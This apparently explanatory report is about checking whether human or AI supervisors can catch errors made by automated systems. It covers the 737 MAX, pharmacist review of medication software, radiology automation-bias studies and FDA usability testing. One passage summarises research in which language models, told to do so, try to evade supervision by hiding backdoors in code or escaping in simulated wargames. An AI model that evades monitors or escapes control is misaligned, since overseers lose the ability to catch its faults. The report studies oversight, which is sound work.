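A precise number can be worse than a vague word if nobody has checked it. The Boeing 737 MAX had a new flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. A faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down when the angle was safe, and the safety assessment relied on the pilots to correct this.

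According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would act immediately to relieve the forces on the controls and would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. Guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, allowed these assumptions. Boeing rated an unwanted activation "major", two grades below "catastrophic", and this rating determined how strict the design requirements were.

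The interpretation of "immediately" as four seconds came from instructions for test pilots, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Test pilots deliberately wait before correcting a fault, often for one second to represent recognition and three to represent reaction. Manufacturers seem to have turned this into a prediction that airline pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees a second, or just over one degree in four seconds, which a pilot should be able to overcome.

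The panel found no studies supporting the four seconds. The three-second part dated back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A test pilot also knows which fault is coming and what to do about it. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer response times, even for events they expected.

Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but it moved the stabilizer directly and did not simulate the faulty sensor that would have moved it in flight, so the pilots heard and felt none of the alarms that such a sensor sets off. BNN Bloomberg's *How a Dumbed Down Calculation Helped Boeing Certify 737 Max Jet* adds that Boeing and the FAA considered pilots' reactions to a stabilizer moving at only 0.20 degrees a second. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that one of Boeing's own test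 pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in an early simulator trial and called the result "catastrophic", but Boeing employees did not tell the FAA.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading on Lion Air flight 610 set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the captain's control column to warn of a stall. The captain's and first officer's instruments also showed different speeds and altitudes. Then MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. Later in the flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few. All 189 people on board died.

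The same aircraft had had the same fault on its previous flight, but a different crew landed it safely. After several pushes, those pilots switched off the electric trim and flew to their destination trimming by hand. Even they did not behave as Boeing had assumed. The captain turned the trim back on and had to switch it off again when the problem returned.

After the crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms and told pilots to leave the electric trim off. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports from a congressional hearing that the FAA expected as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the model's life without a fix. The agency nevertheless concluded that 99 crews in 100 could follow the new instructions and react within ten seconds despite all the alarms, so it assumed what this report calls a catch rate of 99%.

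On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed and killed 157 people. The crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the aircraft was already trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. Shortly before impact, the electric trim appears to have been on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The NTSB found that the safety assessment had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alarms affect a pilot's response. It stressed that its report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

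### What the regulators changed

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing and the makers of all other US-certified airliners to revisit any safety assessment that assumed immediate and correct pilot action, and to account for every alarm that might accompany the fault. It asked the FAA to develop proper methods for validating such assumptions and write those methods into its rules. It also recommended cockpit tools that show pilots which action matters most, and asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators. The Joint Authorities Technical Review went further on timing, saying that manufacturers should justify a recognition time and a reaction time for each failure, in realistic conditions.

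The aircraft changed first. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* records that the FAA approved a modified design and new pilot training in November 2020. In its summary of the review, the FAA (2022) lists several safety issues, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its control over the stabilizer. Fixing any of these reduces the demands on pilots.

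Congress also ordered the FAA to review and update its requirements and guidance on how well cockpits suit the people who use them. This took years. In 2023 a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association was still listing assumptions about crews and pilot response time among its topics for recommendations, according to GAMA (2023). FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule published that August, standardised the criteria for safety assessments. The accompanying guidance, FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, tells manufacturers to support their assumptions and identify the actions the crew must take, which then go into the approved flight manual. This is less specific than requiring a justified response time for each failure, and much depends on what FAA reviewers accept as support.

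### A specification for the pharmacist

The following specification belongs to the guarantee that at most one medication order in 10,000 does harm. **The whole table is invented, including every threshold.**

| Condition | Threshold | How an inspector checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | Current pharmacist's licence and 12 months on the wards; for children's orders, 6 months on a children's ward | Staff records |
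| Training on this software | One day in the past year, including practice on 30 faulty drafts | Training records |
| Caseload | No more than 40 drafts in any hour, with no other duties | Software log and rota |
| Time per decision | No more than 5% of approvals within 15 seconds of opening the draft | Software log |
| Information on screen | Age, weight, allergies, current medicines and kidney results from the past 24 hours, all visible beside the draft | Inspection of 50 random drafts |
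| Fatigue | A 15-minute break after every 2 hours; no more than 6 hours of reviewing in a shift | Rota and login times |
| Authority to refuse | A rejection stops the order at once, takes no more clicks than an approval, and counts against nobody's targets | Trial rejections and written policy |
| Backup | A second qualified pharmacist takes over within 10 minutes; until then drafts wait, and doctors write urgent orders themselves | Monthly drill |

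Training on this software has its own line because a licence shows only that the pharmacist passed an examination in pharmacy. The practice on faulty drafts follows a suggestion from Sterz and colleagues, who cite evidence that people who meet a system's errors in training get better at spotting them later.

The caseload line makes sense only with the words "no other duties". Forty drafts an hour allow 90 seconds each, but a pharmacist who spends 20 minutes of the hour on the telephone has only a minute for each. The line also determines how many staff the guarantee requires. At 2,000 orders a day, the hospital needs 50 hours of reviewing, or nine pharmacists at six hours each.

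The backup arrangements need a plan for urgent orders because some patients can't wait for the second pharmacist. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes a similar arrangement in air traffic control, where basic backup systems do just enough for every aircraft to land safely if the main system becomes unusable.

Each threshold also needs evidence. If the company based its threshold of 40 drafts an hour on a trial with rested volunteers who knew that errors were coming, the figure would be no better than Boeing's four seconds. The trial has to reproduce a normal shift, including its interruptions and false alarms.

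### Strict or loose

A company can make its guarantee stronger by demanding more of the supervisor, but fewer hospitals will then meet the specification. Suppose that trials of the medication software produced these results, which are again invented:

| Specification | Reviewing hours a day | Catch rate | Harmful orders | Hospitals that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: specialists, 20 drafts an hour | 100 | 98% | 1 in 25,000 | 5% |
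| Standard: the table above | 50 | 95% | 1 in 10,000 | 40% |
| Loose: any licensed pharmacist, 80 drafts an hour | 25 | 75% | 1 in 2,000 | 90% |

The strict version looks best on a certificate but covers only one hospital in 20. If the other 19 install the software anyway, their patients have no guarantee. The loose version covers nearly every hospital, but a hospital could meet it and still harm a patient every day.

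The company has a reason to prefer the strict version even if it expects few customers to comply, because the claim sounds impressive and the company can point out that the hospital was understaffed when something goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns of a related problem, that individual overseers become scapegoats for failures that belong to designers or organisations. A certifying body should therefore ask how many likely buyers meet the specification today, and give the guarantee little credit if few do.

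For some products, the manufacturer can't set strict requirements for the supervisor. An automated insulin pump adjusts insulin continuously, often while the patient sleeps, and the patient is the one supervising it. For a child, the supervisor may be a parent with no medical education. The manufacturer can offer training and loud alarms, but it can't restrict supervision to experts, so its safety claim has to hold for ordinary users.

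One solution is to certify several specifications, each with its own limit on harm. A hospital that meets the standard specification on weekdays but only the loose one at weekends would then know that its weekend guarantee is weaker, allowing at most one harmful order in 2,000. This seems more honest than a single guarantee that lapses every weekend without anybody noticing. The drawback is cost, since each specification needs its own trial.

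Another option is to rely less on the supervisor. The Joint Authorities Technical Review favours designs that remove hazards and minimise reliance on pilots. The medication software could block drafts of any dose above a fixed maximum for the patient's weight. If this halved the number of harmful drafts, a catch rate of 90% would be enough to keep harm to one order in 10,000. But the blocked drafts might be the obvious overdoses that pharmacists catch most easily. Pharmacists would then catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, so the company would have to measure the catch rate again.

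### Departures that anyone could predict

Some pharmacists will approve everything in the last half-hour of a shift. Managers will exceed the caseload limit when two people are off sick, and somebody will eventually borrow a colleague's login. Article 14(2) requires oversight to aim to reduce risks in "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as in normal use. A tired pharmacist's unread approvals are clearly foreseeable, though lawyers may disagree about whether they count as misuse.

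Lapses in attention become more likely as the software improves. Sterz and colleagues explain that people who supervise a reliable system can rationally turn their attention to other work. If nothing bad happens for a while, this becomes a habit, which psychologists call "learned carelessness".

For each departure, the specification should state how the hospital will notice it and what happens next:

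- **Unread approvals.** If more than 5% of a pharmacist's approvals in half an hour take under 15 seconds, the software sends her no more drafts and calls the backup.
- **Too few staff.** When the queue exceeds 40 drafts an hour for each pharmacist, the extra drafts wait and doctors write the urgent orders.
- **Missing laboratory results.** The software stops drafting orders for any drug whose dose depends on them.
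- **Borrowed logins.** Each session requires a staff badge, and a supervisor compares the rota with the people at the desks once a week.

The rule about unread approvals catches only supervisors who are careless or in a hurry. A pharmacist who leaves each draft open for 16 seconds while she answers email will satisfy it.

The 5% limit on unread approvals is also too high. Suppose a pharmacist catches 95% of the harmful drafts she reads and approves 5% of all drafts unread, with harmful drafts equally common in both groups. She meets the specification, but her overall catch rate is about 90%, and about one order in 5,100 does harm, nearly twice the promised rate. To keep the promise, she would have to catch every harmful draft she read. With a limit of 2%, catching 97% of them would be enough.

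## Choosing which supervisors to test: how much people and AI reviewers differ

Two pharmacists can meet the same specification and still differ widely in what they catch. Suppose half of the qualifying pharmacists catch 95% of harmful drafts and the other half catch 65%. A trial with equal numbers of each would find an average catch rate of 80%, which leaves one harmful order in every 2,500 orders. On a night when only the weaker half were working, about one order in 1,400 would be harmful, and the hospital could not have predicted this from the trial's results.

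The remedy is to test each *user group* separately, meaning each set of users whose skills or tasks differ enough from other people's to need it. Deciding where to divide the groups is harder. A hospital can conveniently divide users by experience or job title, which it can look up, or by confidence, which it can ask about. Researchers have given the same AI advice to different people often enough to show how far a tester can rely on each of these criteria.

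### Experience counts most when the AI is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
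|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups scored within three points of each other when the suggestion was right, so a tester who used only those cases would have seen no reason to separate them. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of the cases wrong. Requiring many years of practice would therefore have increased the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists caught, but that share would still have been low.

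The suggestions did not come from a real product, as the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, so the percentages don't apply directly to any hospital. A 30% error rate would also be unusually high. People who see fewer errors may trust the system more, so the figures in real use could be worse.

Experienced readers also did badly in a later British study. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the national breast screening programme read 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. On 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, the readers did better with the tool, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%.

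These readers coped with the AI's false alarms but not with the findings it failed to flag. A trial of the medication software would therefore need to include both kinds of error. A pharmacist who reliably spots an overdose in a draft may never notice that the software left out a needed antibiotic, because there is nothing on the screen to check.

Ten readers is a small sample, and the AI was wrong in almost half of the cases, far more often than in ordinary screening. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* calls the work a pilot study and quotes its authors' advice to use the results to design larger ones. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* mentions a separate experiment in Milan, where radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.

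Experience seems to have protected readers completely from an AI's false marks in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when they saw the marks. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way, though each group supplied only 30 readings.

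Experts may be good at dismissing things that an AI wrongly points out but much worse at finding things it leaves out. All three studies fit this explanation, but they covered only 46 readers and three different tasks. This evidence is enough to justify testing new and experienced pharmacists separately, but the experienced ones should not be exempted because of it.

### Benefiting from AI and supervising it

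A much larger study found that experience did not predict how AI assistance affected radiologists. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, asked 140 radiologists to estimate the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without an AI system's estimates. The AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.4-point decrease to a 1.3-point increase on a 100-point scale. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal, the effect ranged from a 5.6-point improvement to an 8.9-point decline.

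Yu and colleagues tried to predict which radiologists would gain from AI assistance. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools didn't help predict this. Radiologists who did badly on their own didn't reliably gain more or less than the others.

This conflicts less with the mammography results than it seems to, because Yu and colleagues measured the average effect of the AI, and the AI was usually close to the truth. Its estimate was within 20 points of the correct one in 176,130 readings and more than 80 points off in only 371. In those 371, assistance increased the radiologists' own error by 16.8 points. A supervisor is there to catch such large mistakes, but they are too rare to affect the average much. Experience could matter a lot for catching them even if it doesn't predict who gains from assistance overall.

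A guarantee also depends on how well the supervisor performs with the AI, regardless of whether the AI has improved her performance. Yu and colleagues found that the radiologists who were best without AI generally remained the best with it. A pharmacist who is excellent alone and gains nothing from the software is a better supervisor than one who improves from poor to mediocre. An ordinary test of professional skill is therefore still useful, though it can't show how a supervisor will react when the software gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

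Comparing people before and after they get an AI system can be misleading, because someone who scores badly on one test has often had some bad luck and will tend to do better on the next even without help. When Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' starting skill and their gain from AI on the same cases, weak radiologists appeared to benefit most, but the relationship was no longer significant when they used separate cases. A hospital that retrains its ten lowest-scoring pharmacists should likewise select them using one set of drafts and measure their improvement on another.

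Some evidence suggests that AI narrows the differences between people. In *The virtual reference radiologist* (2024), radiologists listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75.4% of 240 readings without AI and 78.3% with it. Those with little experience gained most, though the overall gain was small enough to be due to chance. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) also reports higher average accuracy with AI, across 150 mammography examinations. But *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a 2026 review of many experiments, found that junior doctors with AI still did worse than seniors after adjusting for the type of scan. Without that adjustment, seniority made no significant difference.

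A narrowing gap in overall accuracy can also be misleading. Suppose radiologists always behaved as they did in the mammography table. The most experienced would be about 10 percentage points more accurate overall than the least experienced with an AI that was wrong 30% of the time, but only about 3 points more accurate with an AI that was wrong 1% of the time. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that its least experienced radiologists had nearly caught up, even though the gap on cases the AI got wrong would still be 26 points.

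### When the user is a member of the public

Products for the public can't rely on their users having professional training. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each read descriptions of medical problems, named possible conditions and chose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

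| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a language model chose the right level of care about as often as the control group and were worse at naming conditions, even though the model scored high when tested alone.

Some of the loss occurred before the model gave any advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user's first message left out important information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often failed to pick it out. On average the models suggested 2.2 conditions, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final lists, 38.7% were correct, barely better than choosing from the suggestions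 at random.

The models are from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants also weren't ill, so they had less reason to take care. The result still matters for testing, because neither of two methods that don't use human participants predicted it. The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with them. Bean and colleagues then replaced the people with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did badly on different scenarios. They also varied too little, choosing the right level of care either every time or never in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario.

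So if a company tests doctors, or asks a language model to play a parent, it hasn't shown that parents can supervise a child's insulin pump.

### Supervising answers you can't check yourself

A pharmacist usually knows enough to check a draft. As AI systems improve, more supervisors will have to judge work they couldn't do themselves. *Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let a weaker supervisor judge the work of a more capable AI system.

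In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two simple versions of this. In the first study, 192 people answered difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question a language model that they knew was usually right. They answered 71% of the questions correctly, but would have scored 75% if they had always accepted the model's answer.

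Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge supervisors, because someone who approves everything scores 75% here but catches none of the model's errors. People who saw the model's arguments for both possible answers were no more accurate overall than the others, but they did better on questions the model got wrong.

In the second study, 106 freelancers spent around 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online, but they did no better than the model either. Their research also made them more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Experience in medicine, law or invented languages did not significantly predict who did well. In the first study, numeracy was weakly linked to accuracy, but the link disappeared in fuller analyses.

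Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, and concluded that its participants probably did well partly because they knew things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so a group of experts who pass a test today may not pass it with next year's system.

People's existing beliefs can matter too. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream scientific views and half were sceptical. In some sessions, a single AI adviser argued for a randomly chosen answer. In others, two AI systems debated.

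| | Mainstream judges correct | Sceptical judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 55.9% | 64.3% |
| Debate | 71.1% | 69.0% |

With a single adviser, the judges with mainstream views surprisingly did worse than the sceptics. When they started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, they kept that answer in 39.5% of sessions, compared with 60.9% for the sceptics, though each figure rests on fewer than 80 sessions. With a debate, the two groups performed almost equally well. A tester could therefore reasonably merge them when using the debate format, but not when using a single adviser.

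*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 507 people on obscure scientific topics. About half started with a false belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not much better than guessing, while talking to a single adviser didn't help. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, but letting people discuss after the debate didn't improve it. If a hospital wants two pharmacists to check its riskiest drafts, they should probably decide separately.

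### What confidence is good for

Carro and colleagues also found that confident judgments were more often right. After a debate, people were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. With a minimum of 85, accuracy was 75%, but only 27.6% of the judgments qualified.

A hospital could use this to send uncertain cases to a second pharmacist. But with figures like these, almost three-quarters of cases would need a second pharmacist, and a quarter of the rest would still be wrong.

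Confidence is a poor basis for choosing the supervisors themselves. Carro and colleagues compared judgments rather than people, so their result doesn't show that confident people are better judges. The programmers in the first section were usually confident about the defects they had missed. Rahman and colleagues found that people were overconfident, especially when they reported confidence above 80%, and that their confidence was a worse guide to their accuracy after advice from a single AI than after a debate.

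### AI systems as supervisors

Groups are still needed when the reviewer is an AI instead of a person, because evidence that helps one reviewer can mislead another. Carro and colleagues gave debates to language models as well as people. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% with the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that might be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

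AI reviewers can be more accurate than people. When Rahman and colleagues told language models to judge claims as people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, the models were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Without those instructions, the models were right 69.8% of the time. Changing an AI reviewer's instructions can therefore matter as much as replacing the reviewer.

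The gap in ability between the reviewer and the system under review matters too. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which one side supervises and the other tries to evade supervision. They gave each model ratings like those of chess players. If the supervisor's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the supervisor wins with probability

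1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the supervisor a 50% chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives it one chance in 11. Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to each model's general ability, for which they used a public chatbot ranking. They estimated how often supervision would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | Supervisor's task | Estimated success |
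|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

These estimates already assume the best possible chain of intermediate supervisors, each overseeing a slightly stronger system. A judge who picked a side at random in Debate would succeed 50% of the time, so its much higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean that oversight works better there than in the other games.

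Success also depends on how much each side improves at its own task as its general ability grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer and an attacker are evenly matched, and each gains 200 points of general ability. If that adds 40 points to the reviewer's rating at finding faults and 160 to the attacker's at hiding them, the reviewer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 33%, even though the general gap between the two models hasn't changed.

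Engels and colleagues saw something like this in Backdoor Code, where the attackers' ratings rose much faster with general ability than the reviewers' did. Stronger attackers more often wrote a fault that worked, but they were no better at hiding a working one. In debate, greater general ability helped the judges but not the debaters. The games are much simpler than real attacks, and the models misbehaved only because the researchers told them to, so the percentages are not forecasts for real products.

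*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) shows how much the results depend on the exact pair of models. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers then added a critic, another copy of the stronger model, which could agree or disagree with the answer. They scored the judge by giving equal weight to its performance on correct and incorrect answers.

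| Stronger model | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |

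The stronger model leads by almost the same margin in the top two pairs, 8.5 and 8.7 points, but the critic helped one judge a lot and the other hardly at all. Qwen3.5-35B benefited from a critic when it was the judge, but did not help a smaller model when it was the critic. With a simpler prompt, the top pair's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by proposing that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's objections itself. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked much less on its own once it had the critic's input. This drop in checking resembles automation bias in people. The explanation fits all five pairs, but that is a small sample, and every task had answers that a computer could check.

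It does suggest an inexpensive test to run before anyone relies on an AI reviewer. The test measures whether the critic beats the judge on problems with known answers, and includes reading the transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The result applies only to that pair of models, those prompts and that kind of task, so the company needs to repeat the test if it changes any of them.

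The procedure can also affect how accurate a judge is. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let two AI advisers look for exactly where they disagreed and change their minds. Weaker AI judges were then right 62.1% of the time on expert-level questions, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. The method assumes that the advisers are honest, and it gives the judge little protection if both settle on the same wrong answer.

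Adding reviewers helps only if they differ. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% for panels of seven reviewers drawn from different models, but did not improve it for panels of seven copies of one model.

### Drawing the groups for the hospital

For the medication software, it makes sense to test pharmacists in their first few years separately from those with long experience, and children's wards separately from adult wards. Self-rated confidence is a poor basis for grouping supervisors, and so is familiarity with AI, which made no measurable difference among the radiologists or the programmers.

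Every group needs its share of *seeded errors*, known errors that testers place among real cases, because differences between supervisors may appear only there. The errors should include missing orders as well as wrong ones. Each extra group makes the trial larger, so the company might begin with a small mixed trial and separate only the groups whose catch rates seem to differ.

Supervisors in the same group will probably still differ a lot, since job titles and years of service predict so little. If some experienced pharmacists catch 98% of harmful drafts and others 70%, a guarantee based on the average for "experienced pharmacists" won't protect the patients of the weaker ones. The company can base its guarantee on the weaker members of each group, but it would then have to promise less. Or it can measure each person, as Yu and colleagues advise, by requiring every pharmacist to pass a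 test with seeded errors before supervising the software. A hospital can check beforehand whether a pharmacist has passed, but the company would still have to show that people who pass the test also catch errors on an ordinary shift.

Changing the software may be cheaper than testing more groups. If the screen showed the best argument against each high-risk draft beside the argument for it, the differences between pharmacists might shrink, as they did between the mainstream and sceptical judges. This is a guess until somebody tries it with pharmacists, and reading both arguments would take them longer.

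## Testing the system with supervisors and calculating what the results support

A company that claims pharmacists catch 95% of harmful drafts can support the claim with a checklist of how a hospital organises supervision, or with a behavioural test that records what pharmacists catch. Langer and colleagues treat these as two ends of a range.

Checklists are cheap, but nobody can write a complete one because an auditor could always add more requirements about skills, working hours and job design. Langer and colleagues add that behavioural tests are expensive and that one is often not enough. Finding out which way of explaining the AI's output helps supervisors most takes a separate experiment, and a reliable answer may take several. The tester also has to know which outputs were wrong, which is easy for a tenfold overdose but hard for an unfair hiring decision because definitions of fairness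 conflict.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with behavioural tests, for example by adding a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a hospital with a weak pharmacist can also clearly pass a checklist, so it seems better to use the two methods for different purposes. A trial can establish that pharmacists of kind S, working in conditions C, catch 95% of harmful drafts. A checklist can then establish whether each hospital has pharmacists of kind S working in conditions C.

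Carmakers already mix the two methods. EUCAR (2022), a code of practice for automated driving from the European carmakers' research association, consists of yes-or-no questions. A company can answer some of them properly only by testing people. One such question is whether drivers respond when the car requires them to take over. Under the code, a company can sign off this part based on user tests, expert assessment or both, so it could answer "yes" without testing any ordinary drivers.

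### How the FDA tests devices with their users

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a detailed behavioural test for medical devices called *human-factors validation*. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (FDA, 2016) describes the steps below. The current edition was published in August 2026. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), it does not fundamentally change what the agency expects of validation tests. Research Collective, another consultancy, lists the changes as updated definitions, a revised section on documentation and the removal of a template for reports.

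1. The company lists the *critical tasks*, which are those that could cause serious harm if the user did them wrongly or not at all. It chooses them by the severity of the harm, because the probability of a human error is very hard to estimate in advance. For the medication software, spotting an overdose is a critical task, and so is noticing a missing antibiotic.
2. It tests the final product, with the same screens, labels and instructions that buyers will get.
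3. It recruits at least 15 people from each distinct user group. They have to represent real users, so the company's employees can't take part unless the product is one that only employees will use.
4. It gives them the training that real users will get, and then waits, because people forget. An hour's lunch break is sometimes enough, but some products call for a gap of a day or more.
5. The participants do every critical task in realistic conditions, with interruptions, dim light or several alarms if those could affect them. Nobody helps them or asks them to think aloud. They can read the manual if they like, but nobody tells them to.
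6. Observers record errors and also *close calls*, where somebody makes a mistake but recovers in time. The company has to define success for each task beforehand.
7. An interviewer asks open, neutral questions about every error and difficulty.
8. The company works out why each serious error happened, changes the product if a change would help, and tests the changed part again.

The interviews matter because people often don't realize they have made a mistake, and others get confused and nearly make one. In one of the FDA's invented examples, three participants start flushing an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient, and the observers can't tell why. In the interviews, the three say the options on the screen confused them, and two people who did the task correctly mention the same problem. The company redesigns the screen, and nobody makes the error in the next test.

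If a company finds serious errors, the FDA doesn't accept a promise of "additional training" without data showing that the training works. The same rule applies to rewritten instructions, and the FDA doesn't accept a promise to fix the design in a later version. A company selling a supervised AI system therefore can't just promise to remind pharmacists to be careful, even though that costs nothing and sounds responsible.

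The FDA accepts some errors that no redesign would prevent. Its example is people who habitually skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger for a blood glucose test, even though they have read the warning and know the risk. The FDA would tolerate this because the meter's benefits outweigh the risk of infection. A guarantee that depends on supervisors can't be justified this way. If a third of pharmacists, out of habit, never look at the kidney results, the software may still do more good than harm, but any guarantee that relied on their looking is false.

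The method also focuses on the user interface. At the public briefing recorded in FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), officials discussed software that detects lesions in the gut. If a company changes the detection algorithm but not the interface, it can send the FDA a short summary instead of new validation data. With a supervised AI system, this could leave a risk untested, because a new algorithm may make errors that are harder to spot on the same screen.

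### Why 15 people?

The FDA bases the number on a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people with varying computer experience used the same software. Faulkner drew 100 samples of each of several sizes from these users and compared how many of the known problems the samples would have revealed.

| People in the sample | Problems found, worst sample | Problems found, average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 85.6% |
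| 10 | 82% | 94.7% |
| 15 | 90% | 97.1% |
| 20 | 95% | 98.4% |
| 30 | 97% | 99.0% |

Beyond 15 people, extra participants add little. Outsourced Pharma (2019) reports that IEC 62366-2, an international publication on the usability of medical devices, also gives 15 per group. But that number comes from Faulkner too, so it isn't independent evidence. The FDA notes that people differ in how likely they are to run into a problem, that subtle problems need larger samples, and that some types of device may need more than 15 people.

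Faulkner's percentages are shares of the problems in one program, not shares of users who will fail. A button that confuses one user in five has a 96% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁵) of confusing at least one person in a test of 15. That chance falls to 54% for a button that confuses one user in 20, and to 14% for one that confuses one user in 100.

The FDA calls validation "primarily a qualitative rather than a quantitative exercise". Its purpose is to find what causes errors so that the company can improve the design, not to measure how often errors happen. According to slides from a National Academies board, numerical pass marks fell out of favour because some manufacturers tried to game them. A manufacturer might set a target such as 90% of new users programming a drug pump within five minutes. Some reported beating their target without explaining the risk from the failures they had seen.

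That is a good reason to investigate every failure, but testing 15 people can't establish a 95% catch rate. If f is the true share of users who would fail a task, the chance that 15 randomly chosen users all pass is (1 − f)¹⁵, which falls to 5% when f is about 18%. So if all 15 pass, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 18%. If pharmacists missed harmful drafts at that rate, about one order in 2,800 would do harm.

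### How carmakers turn passes into percentages

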